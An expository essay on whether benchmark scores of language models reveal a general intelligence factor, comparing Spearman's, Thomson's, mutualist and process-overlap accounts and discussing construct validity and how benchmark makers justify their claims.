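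Published figures for the strength of a general factor are hard to compare because researchers calculate them in different ways. In this table the squared loadings average 0.575, so the factor accounts for 57.5% of the variance in the scores. Principal component analysis, which uses the weighted sum of the scores that varies most, gives 67% for the same table because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Other researchers report a factor's share of the common variance, which is the variance that all the factors together explain. Here that share is 100% because there is only one factor.

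### Thomson's random elements

Spearman took the general factor as evidence of a common cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, replied in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* that the same pattern of correlations could arise without a common cause. His argument is easiest to follow in its later form, in which each test draws on a random sample from a large pool.

Suppose the mind has N small elements, which might be habits, facts or connections between nerve cells. People differ in how strong each element is, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. Each test draws on a random selection of elements, and the score is the sum of their strengths. If vocabulary draws on a share p of the elements and arithmetic on a share q, they will have about pqN elements in common. When each element has a variance of 1, the covariance of the two scores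 equals the number of shared elements, and the variance of each score equals the number of elements it uses. The expected correlation is therefore

r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

This is √p × √q, a product of one number for each test, as Spearman's theory predicts. A test's loading is now the square root of its share of the elements.

If vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and memory draw on 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the elements, Thomson's model gives exactly the table above. With 1,000 elements, vocabulary uses 810 and arithmetic 640, and they share about 518. Dividing 518 by √(810 × 640) gives their correlation, 0.72. About 91 elements are used in all four tests by chance. This number falls towards zero as the psychologist adds tests, but the correlations keep the same pattern.

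A program would still find a general factor in such data, and the factor would match the sum of a person's strengths over all 1,000 elements. This sum correlates at 0.9 with vocabulary, just as θ did, but it causes nothing on its own. It is like a household's total wealth, which helps predict what the household can afford even though the money is in many separate places.

The table of correlations can't distinguish Spearman's theory from Thomson's, however many people take the tests. The theories differ on how altering someone's mind would affect their test scores. In Spearman's theory, raising θ would improve every score in proportion to its loading. In Thomson's, strengthening one element would slightly improve scores only on the tests that draw on it.

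### Abilities that help or limit one another

Two later theories also explain the correlations without a single cause. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism in 2006. They suggested that abilities help one another grow during childhood. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, for instance, and reading teaches the child more words. In a simplified version with two abilities, growth stops when

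x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

Here K is the limit each ability would reach alone, and m is how much each helps the other. Solving the equations gives x₁ proportional to K₁ + mK₂ and x₂ proportional to K₂ + mK₁, so each ability depends partly on the other's limit. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally from child to child, the final abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). With m at 0.3 this is 0.55, although the two abilities shared no factor at the start.

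Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. As in Thomson's theory, each test draws on several processes, but the selection is not random. Executive processes, such as controlling attention, are used in many kinds of test, while others are used only for language or only for spatial reasoning. Strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another. For example, a vocabulary question and a rotation puzzle might each require attention plus a skill of their own. Someone who keeps attention with a probability of 0.6 and has each special skill with a probability of 0.9 will succeed 54% of the time on each. Raising attention to 0.9 would raise both results to 81%, whereas a perfect vocabulary would raise only the vocabulary result, to 60%. Attention limits performance on both tests, which makes their scores correlate. But there are several executive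 processes, and none has to be involved in every test.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity in the scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that explains it. According to Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap theory, psychometric g exists, at least in a limited form, but psychological g does not. A neutral evaluator can also report the regularity. Whether a test is valid if no single capacity explains its scores is a separate question.

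### What realists can point to

Krakauer also lists the main evidence for the realist side. When different people design sets of tests to measure apparently different abilities, the general factors from those sets correlate at more than 0.95. The general factor predicts education, job performance and health. In a large survey of earlier studies, John Carroll found it at the top of a hierarchy, above broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, with narrow skills at the bottom. Researchers have also reported a general factor in mice.

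The agreement between sets of tests is good evidence that the factor isn't a product of one psychologist's choice of questions. But Thomson's model also predicts this agreement. If two sets each contain n tests, and every test draws on a random share p of the elements, the total scores on the two sets should correlate at np/(np + 1 − p). With 20 tests in each set and p at one half, the correlation is 0.95. Both totals come close to the sum over all elements, because the 20 tests in each set together draw on almost every element.

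The fact that test scores predict job performance doesn't show that intelligence is one thing either, since jobs could draw on the same elements as the tests. Correlated scores in mice make it unlikely that schooling or language produces the whole pattern, which counts against a version of mutualism that relies on reading lessons. But a mouse's abilities could also overlap or strengthen one another.

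Realists can fairly reply that nobody has identified Thomson's elements, and that a theory positing thousands of unobserved causes isn't obviously more cautious than one positing a single cause. The elements might also have a cause in common. If some people's nerve cells work more efficiently throughout the brain, all their elements could be stronger, and that efficiency would be a general cause underlying the elements. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, for example, identified g with processing speed or neural efficiency. Claims like his are more useful because they go beyond the correlations. Researchers can try to measure the proposed cause without a mental test and then see whether it predicts all the scores.

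### Language models as test-takers

The same methods work with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Ryan Burnell and three colleagues applied them this way in 2023, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, and David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did so on a larger scale in 2024. More recent analyses include *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026).

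| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | none given | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 1 |

Language models clearly show a positive manifold, meaning that their scores on different tests correlate positively, but the number of factors found ranges from one to five. That number depends partly on the tests and partly on the rule for keeping factors. The 19 tests in Kearns's analysis all come from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks range from spotting sarcasm to tracking objects that people swap. Zhu mentions another analysis, of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, that found eight factors using a rule that tends to keep more factors.

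The samples have weaknesses too. The 2023 study had only 29 models, and its three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, fit the scores poorly by the usual standards. Zhu and Haznitrama and colleagues both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent. Models are also often near-copies of one another, and Ilić and Gignac removed most of their initial 3,862 models as redundant.

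Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what the general factor reflects "achievement" rather than "intelligence." Psychologists use "achievement" for what someone has learned, and "fluid intelligence" for the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. According to Krakauer, they found little evidence of fluid intelligence in the models. Their caution makes sense because developers train different models on much of the same internet text. A model that has absorbed more of that text will do better on many benchmarks, whether or not it reasons well about new problems.

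### Size and release date as common causes

If a psychologist tests children aged five to fifteen, their scores on different tests will correlate very strongly, because older children do better at almost everything. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlations will be lower. Language models vary in a similar way, since large models tend to beat small ones and new models tend to beat old ones.

To measure the effect of model size, Kearns predicted each score from the model's parameter count and then correlated what was left over. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations between a few pairs of tests became slightly negative. Size therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the positive manifold.

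Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance in a standard factor analysis, but only 41% in Kearns's own model, which adds size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve. The share was also 41% when Kearns used the curve without size, so the drop came from the curve. Size explained a little under half the variance in the original factor, which is a lot, but too little for the factor to be merely a proxy for size.

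Krakauer instead removed the effect of time. For 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's linear trend over time, the first component still explained 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks were still positive.

A realist could object to both adjustments. If making a model larger makes it more intelligent, then subtracting the effect of size also subtracts some of the intelligence. The adjusted figures are more useful for comparing models of similar size or age, but they don't show what causes the remaining correlations. A company with better engineers and cleaner data may improve its models on every benchmark at once, which would produce correlations whether or not the models had one central ability.

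### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in language models peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and then declined as developers began to specialize. The analysis uses four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance. It explained 80% among seven models from the next six months and 64% among four later models.

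The last figure is almost no evidence of a decline. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the middle group, so that any remaining correlation was due to chance, and the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. With only four models, chance can produce an even larger first component. Krakauer acknowledges that the four-model group is too small for a statistical test and calls the result descriptive.

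The earlier drop is better supported. On a set of five benchmarks, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each group. But correlations also fall when the models in a group become more alike in overall ability. Suppose each score is a model's ability plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1. If ability has a standard deviation of 3, two tests correlate at 9/10 = 0.90, and the first component of four tests explains about 92% of the variance. If ability varies half as much in the next group, the correlation falls to 2.25/3.25 = 0.69 and the first component's share to 77%, even though the relationship between abilities hasn't changed. This may have happened here, because average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%, and scores have less room to differ near the top of a benchmark.

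Krakauer also finds that most correlations turn negative once the first component has been subtracted, and concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But the subtraction alone would produce that result. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the component, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to almost zero, and a model with a positive leftover on one benchmark must have negative leftovers elsewhere. If the leftovers vary by the same amount on every benchmark, their correlations average about −0.25 even when there are no trade-offs, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. Some pairs differ clearly from this average. For example, the leftovers for competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions correlate at 0.59, which suggests that the two share something beyond the general factor, although 19 models is a small sample for establishing that.

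### A plain average against three factors

Zhu's analysis is the most detailed test so far of whether one number is enough. It uses the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and two tests in which a model uses software tools to carry out customers' requests. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and reports the ones that failed.

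Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The first component accounted for as much variance as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, while random data would rarely give more than 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data can reach, so parallel analysis kept one factor. A single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu also extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was. It accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

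A model's release date explained about half the variance in its scores on this factor. When Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the common variance fell to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7, so the analysis doesn't reliably show that the share fell.

Under the rule Zhu had chosen, the economic benchmarks did not form their own factor. After the adjustment for time, they clustered on one of the three factors, but so did a test of general knowledge, which had a higher loading than either customer-service test. It would therefore be hard to call that cluster an economic ability, even tentatively.

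Zhu then withheld each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variance in the withheld scores for models not used to fit the prediction. Three factors explained 80.8%. Another predictor, labelled "first factor", explained only 11%.

The 11% predictor seems to use just one of three factors that Zhu extracted and then rotated. Rotation re-expresses the factors so that each lines up with a cluster of benchmarks. This spreads what all the benchmarks share over the three factors, so none of them represents it alone. The 11% therefore probably doesn't show that a general factor predicts far worse than an average. A true general factor would behave much like the average, because if eleven benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and one factor explains this, their average correlates with the factor at about 0.99.

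Three factors predicted scores slightly better than the average did, but only with linear methods, which predict a score from a weighted sum of the inputs. Random forests and gradient boosting, which sort the models with a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted worse from three factors than from the average. Zhu puts more weight on the linear methods because they made smaller errors. The advantage of three factors needn't come from three separate abilities, because using three factors also lets a linear method give some benchmarks more weight than others for each prediction. That should help with Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, because the other eleven benchmarks include a test of hard tasks of the same kind. Zhu found a similar advantage when predicting the eight other benchmarks, so it isn't specific to economic work.

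The 77% is somewhat encouraging for an evaluator who wants to stay neutral about what intelligence is, because a plain average requires no latent variable and predicted unseen benchmarks nearly as well as the factors did. But release timing and model size alone explained 46% of the variance, so much of the average's success comes from separating old and small models from new and large ones. That won't help a firm choose between two large models released in the same month.

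### One scale for many benchmarks

An average also needs every model to have taken the same tests, and only 96 of Zhu's 548 configurations had. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, has a way around this in its Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It applies the two-parameter curve from item-response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

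score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. A model that scores 73% on it gets a capability of 3, and the formula then predicts a score of 27% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 4 and the same slope. This lets Epoch compare an old model with a new one that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they took.

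As with other item-response models, users can treat C as a statistical convenience, even though the index looks like a measurement of general intelligence because C stands where a realist would put it in the formula. The scale is also partly a convention. If Epoch added 5 to every capability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved every slope, the predictions would stay the same. A model with an index of 160 is therefore not twice as capable as one with 80.

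The formula does assume that one dimension is enough, which can cause errors whatever one thinks about intelligence. Two models with the same C have the same predicted score on every benchmark, so the formula treats GPT-6 Astra's lead in terminal work and Claude Fable 5.1's lead in scientific programming as noise. It can also overrate a model that is good at coding and little else. If the developer reports only coding results, the model gets a high C and therefore high predicted scores on law and medicine too. A user can guard against these errors by checking how many kinds of benchmark were used to calculate a model's index and how far its real scores are from the predicted ones.

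### Do intelligence tests predict other performance?

Dhar and colleagues claim that intelligence benchmarks have little correlation with practical performance. The strong correlations among benchmarks seem to conflict with this claim, but whether they do depends on how intelligence is measured. If it is measured by the general factor, or by the average that stands in for it, intelligence predicts performance on paid professional tasks and customer service rather well. If it is measured by ARC-AGI scores, as in the 2025 plots, Zhu's results neither support nor refute the claim, because ARC-AGI isn't among the twelve benchmarks.

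Haznitrama and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, test-takers work out the missing figure in a grid. In the second test, they look for tokens hidden in boxes without searching needlessly, and in the third, they sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.97, but even 0.5 is well above zero. So scores on at least one set of tests of supposedly basic abilities do correlate with broad performance.

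The picture version of Raven's matrices, by contrast, correlated at 0.87 with the second edition of ARC-AGI, though across only six models, and at just 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. This fits the claim of Dhar and colleagues quite well, since a model's skill at abstract picture puzzles seems to predict little about its other work. But the result may depend more on how well the models process images than on how well they reason. The models generally did worse on images than on text, while people found the picture version easier. A realist could say that trouble processing images is hiding the models' intelligence, and could test this by giving the same puzzles as text to many more models.

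### The generality of a population

Krakauer points out that psychologists use "general" intelligence to refer to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. Dhar and colleagues, like the drafters of the AI Act, use "general" for the range of things one system can do. The maze study showed that a factor reflects only how the members of a group differ, so generality in one sense can exist without generality in the other.

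Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on programming, 60, 70 and 80 on translation, and 1, 2 and 3 on planning a journey. The correlations are all perfect, so one factor explains all the differences between the models' scores. Yet none of the models can plan a journey, and the correlations don't reflect this shared weakness.

Correlations between scores can also fall sharply while models become more capable across a range of tasks. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on programming, and each gets the same score on translation as on programming, so the correlation is 1. Developers then improve the weaker two, so that the first scores 90 on programming and 60 on translation, and the second scores 60 and 90. The third stays at 80 on both. The correlation is now −0.93, although two models have improved at both tasks and none has become worse at either.

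Krakauer concludes from the factor's weakening that AI is not developing towards artificial general intelligence. Even if the factor has weakened, that conclusion holds only for generality in the psychologists' sense. To judge generality in the AI Act's sense, an official would have to look at what each model can do, which would be possible even if there were only one model on the market and so no correlations to calculate.

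## Does a valid test need a theory of what it tests?

Most test results for AI models appear under headings such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and these headings can be wrong. For example, one item in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in language models, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model with a bias towards men would choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of benchmarks, and found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks. Yet developers of commercial models often report no measure of bias other than BBQ.

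The problem here is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists call the attribute a test is named for, such as bias or reasoning, a "construct". A researcher can suspect that BBQ measures the wrong construct only if she has some idea of how bias and reasoning should relate to other things. The most serious argument against neutrality about what intelligence is holds that every test of an ability depends on ideas like these, so an evaluator who refuses to have a theory does not know what she is measuring.

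### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) make the classic version of this argument in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. If the tester claims only that X predicts sweating, the correlation is all the evidence she needs. But if she claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition instead.

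To answer the critic, she has to work out what else should be true of anxious people. They should seem tense to their friends, think less efficiently after a painful electric shock, and get high scores on other anxiety tests. In the example, X correlates with these at 0.45, 0.55 and 0.68. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call such a web of expected relations a nomological network, or network of laws. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. By the same logic, someone who says that a benchmark measures reasoning has only named the benchmark unless she can list other things that good reasoners do well.

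But Cronbach and Meehl don't demand such a theory for every test. A tester needs one when neither an outside criterion nor a defined collection of tasks adequately defines what she wants to measure. If a collection of tasks does define it, she can rely on content validity, which means specifying the collection and sampling from it systematically. A teacher who draws 50 words at random from the 5,000 in a syllabus has a valid test of how many of those 5,000 a child can spell, and needs no theory of spelling. A neutral evaluator can treat her task distribution the same way, as long as she accepts that she is measuring only success on those tasks.

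The theory also doesn't have to come first. People first noticed that some objects feel hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury roughly matched their sense of touch and gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points for a given material. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of particles, came later. By then people trusted the thermometer more than their sense of touch, which had been the original standard.

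Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar history for intelligence tests. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists trusted the test and looked for something that had distorted the teachers' judgment or held the child back. But they had weaker grounds for this trust than physicists, who could justify trusting the thermometer over touch by pointing to constant melting points and a theory of heat. The psychologists had only correlations, which several theories explain equally well.

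### Validity as cause and effect

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a simpler and stricter standard. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations can be evidence for this, but they don't make a test valid. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, spelling and arithmetic, much as a test of scholastic ability should. But differences in scholastic ability don't cause differences in shoe size, so shoe size is not a valid test of scholastic ability.

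Under this definition, a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the scores. No measure of general capability can meet that requirement, because general capability consists of a system's successes and so can't cause them, just as a decathlon total doesn't make an athlete jump further. An evaluator who stays neutral about what intelligence is therefore can't accept this definition and still call her measure valid.

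If her test failed the causal definition of validity, an evaluator who takes no position on what intelligence is would lose only the right to treat its score like a thermometer reading, which is caused by the temperature it measures. She never claimed that right. A consumer price index fails the same definition, because the index doesn't cause bread to cost more, but statisticians can still judge whether it is a good index by checking that its basket matches what households buy.

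### When every test defines its own concept

A tester could try to avoid needing a theory by defining her construct as whatever her test measures. *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) describes this operationalist thinking as common throughout psychology and lists it among the reasons psychologists have not made better use of measurement theory. Under this view, as under Bridgman's, two different tests can never measure the same thing, so correcting ten wrong answers in a benchmark's key would change what the benchmark measures rather than make it more accurate.

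Some operationalists allowed an exception for a new test that predicts scores on an older, well-established one. They said testers could use what they know about the old test to judge the new one. Cronbach and Meehl objected that this is safe only when the two tests correlate so highly that they share almost all the reliable variation in their scores.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose an old test correlates at 0.5 with success at work, and a new test correlates at 0.8 with the old one. If r is the correlation between the tests and s is the old test's correlation with success, the new test's correlation with success must lie within

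rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If an old test correlates with success at 0.5, and a new test correlates with the old one at 0.8, the new test's correlation with success could be anywhere from −0.12, which is weakly negative, to 0.92, which is very strong. Even if the two tests correlate at 0.99, the range is 0.37 to 0.62.

Neutral evaluators can avoid this problem by defining what they measure as performance on a distribution of tasks instead of on a particular test. Two polling companies interview different people, but both estimate how the whole electorate would vote. Similarly, if a model would succeed on 60% of the tasks in a distribution, and two evaluators each test it on 400 tasks drawn at random, their scores will usually be within seven percentage points of each other, and both will be estimates of that 60%. Defining the measure this way also lets evaluators correct an answer key, since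 a wrong key makes the estimate worse. This defence works only for evaluators who have defined a distribution and sampled from it.

### Intelligence as an index

*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) defends the claim in its title, ten years after Borsboom helped write the strict definition of validity. It starts from mutualism, the theory that abilities correlate because they help one another grow. If mutualism is right, no single quantity underlies an IQ score. The score is just a formative index, a summary of its components like the Dow Jones Industrial Average.

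The two positions are consistent. Under the 2004 definition, a test can't be valid for an attribute that doesn't exist, so van der Maas and colleagues doubt that "intelligence measurement" is the right phrase for an index. But if people insist on the phrase, they say, intelligence can only be whatever the tests measure. They don't extend this to every ability. Working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time, may well depend on specific brain processes, and a test could then measure it in the strict sense.

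The parts of an index don't need to share a common cause, or even correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition, including heartbeat and breathing. Doctors use the total to decide whether the baby needs immediate help. Even if heartbeat and breathing were uncorrelated across babies, both would belong in the score, because a problem with either is dangerous.

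An index does need a purpose and a rule for what to include. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest choosing tests mainly by how well they predict success in education, society or work. They add that the number of books a person owns might then reasonably belong in an intelligence index, because books could help a person's abilities reinforce one another.

This rule is too permissive when applied to AI. Zhu found that release date and size alone predict a good deal about a model's benchmark scores. By the standard of predictive value, release date would belong in a capability index, and a developer could raise a model's score by delaying its launch. Such an index might suit someone forecasting next year's benchmark results, but someone who wants a record of what the model can do needs a further rule that only performance on tasks counts. She can use predictive value to choose among tasks, but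 not to decide what the index is meant to measure.

"What the test measures" is a defensible definition when the test has a purpose and a rule. It avoids the worst fault of operationalism because people can still ask whether an index serves its purpose. A price index that leaves out rent is a poor guide to the cost of living, even though it perfectly measures the price of its own basket. The definition still has the problem that two IQ tests with different components are different indexes, however closely they correlate.

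The formative reading also doesn't require mutualism to be true, since an index can estimate a real quantity, as an average of thermometer readings does. A neutral evaluator can therefore use the arithmetic and purpose described by van der Maas and colleagues without sharing their doubts about a general cause.

### What benchmark makers do

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark makers justify their claims. They searched about 46,000 papers from leading machine learning and language technology conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were for concepts with many possible definitions or no clear one, such as harmlessness. Only about 41% of the papers had a widely agreed definition.

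Only 53.4% of the reviewed papers gave evidence of construct validity, and even a suggestion by a benchmark's makers that it captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Just 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

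The sampling figures are a particular problem for evaluators who want to stay neutral. The polling defence requires items to be drawn at random from a defined set of possible items. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks drew their items purely this way, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that happened to be easy to get. Random sampling needs no theory of intelligence, so these evaluators have no excuse for neglecting it.

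Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school arithmetic word problems, a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. They consider the same scores weaker evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two skills.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network of expected relations, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

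Desai and colleagues ran this kind of check on 48 AI benchmarks. They had gathered 56 but removed those on which models scored too similarly or had problems formatting their answers. If benchmarks measure what their names say, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But the correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were often just as high as those between reasoning benchmarks.

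They also hid a fifth of the individual answers for each pair of benchmarks and predicted them in two ways, once from a single ability for each model and once from a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. So the reasoning benchmarks were no more distinct from the knowledge benchmarks than they were from one another. The method can detect a real difference, because AUC rose by 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they avoid refusing harmless ones.

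Reasoning and knowledge may still be different things in language models. Desai and colleagues point out that they did not remove the general dimension on which some models do better at everything. The openly available models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and such a wide range could hide a difference that would show among models of similar size.

They also found that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). The format may be multiple choice, a free answer compared with a key, or an answer judged by another language model. An evaluator who averages twenty multiple-choice benchmarks is therefore partly measuring how well models handle multiple choice. She can correct this by varying the formats, but she would notice it only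 by comparing the tests with one another, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

### Networks for language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should build the nomological network before the benchmark. He considers the causal definition too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who look for mechanisms inside models have mostly found them for narrow tasks, such as recalling where Paris is or adding numbers.

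He also considers Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's approach, in which a tester has to justify each inference she draws from a score and each use she makes of it. This approach avoids claims about what exists, but he thinks it gives researchers too little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

His procedure for a reasoning benchmark has four steps. Researchers first list the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and say how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In his example, it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. They then build and validate a test for each task, combine the results with weights, and check whether the correlations across many models match the ones they expected. Finally, they resolve any conflicts by changing either the tests or the network of expected relations.

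The last step is the hardest, because a surprising correlation doesn't show whether the benchmark or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible now, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmark could keep any theory regardless of the evidence.

The theory predicts that reasoning and working memory scores correlate across models. He writes that a model with very high reasoning scores and very low working memory scores would conflict with the theory, but it need not. Even if every model had strong reasoning and weak working memory, the two scores could be perfectly correlated, because the better reasoners could still have the better memories.

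Freiesleben wants benchmarks to rest on a theory but not on realism, since a construct in his network needs only a consistent place among other constructs. People disputing neutrality often treat needing a theory and needing realism as the same requirement. On Freiesleben's account, an evaluator who claims that a model reasons well therefore needs a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities, but she can remain neutral about whether anything inside the model corresponds to reasoning. If she reports only average success on stated tasks, she makes no claim about reasoning and needs no such theory.

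### Ten abilities at 10% each

The network in Freiesleben's example is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores, including the hierarchy of abilities that John Carroll found. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same theory to define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper derives ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each a tenth of the total score.

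| Ability (points out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

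OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the table shows where models stood in 2025. The scores also involve judgment, because the framework specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals.

The theory is most useful for coverage, because its list prompts evaluators to test abilities they might otherwise miss. Someone who assembled a suite from popular benchmarks would find plenty of mathematics, but might never ask a model to recall a conversation from the day before. The theory also helps with diagnosis, since a developer learns much more from the zero for long-term memory storage than from the total. It is less useful for prediction, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

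Models can partly make up for a missing long-term memory by keeping a large amount of text in view while they work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. An evaluator could test this causal claim by giving the same month-long project to one model with a lasting memory and another that can only keep a large amount of text in view. If both did equally well, the distinction between the two kinds of memory would not matter for that work, even if it matters in people.

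It is doubtful that a list of abilities drawn from people fits machines. Since factors reflect only how people differ, the theory can miss a capacity that all healthy adults have equally but a machine lacks. Bean and colleagues also note that language models are sensitive to small changes in a question's wording. Examiners seldom need to ask people the same question in several ways, so a test battery built for people can easily miss this weakness.

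The list may also include things that mean little in a machine. Part of the speed score depends on reaction time and how quickly the system moves a mouse pointer, so faster chips could raise the score without any change to the model.

Even so, Freiesleben gives a good reason to start with the human list. When people hear that a model reasons well, they assume it can do what a person who reasons well can do. A test based on the human meaning of "reasoning" at least checks that assumption. He expects that a network for language models may eventually look different from the human one.

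Research on human minds doesn't settle what should be on the list either. Google DeepMind's ten faculties include metacognition and social cognition, but not mathematics or speed. The effect of equal weights also depends on how the list divides abilities, as it did when an evaluator split translation in two. Working memory, storage and retrieval together make up 30% of the total in the table, three times as much as reasoning. If these three counted as one ability, and all eight abilities had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 65% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 would score 29%.

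### Rating what tasks demand

A theory can also describe tasks instead of minds. Bean and colleagues suggest that rating how much reading and reasoning each GSM8K problem requires could separate the two skills. Lexin Zhou and colleagues generalized this idea in 2025. They wrote 18 scales for a question's demands, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and had a language model rate thousands of questions from 63 tasks. They then described each of 15 language models by the level of demand it could handle on each scale.

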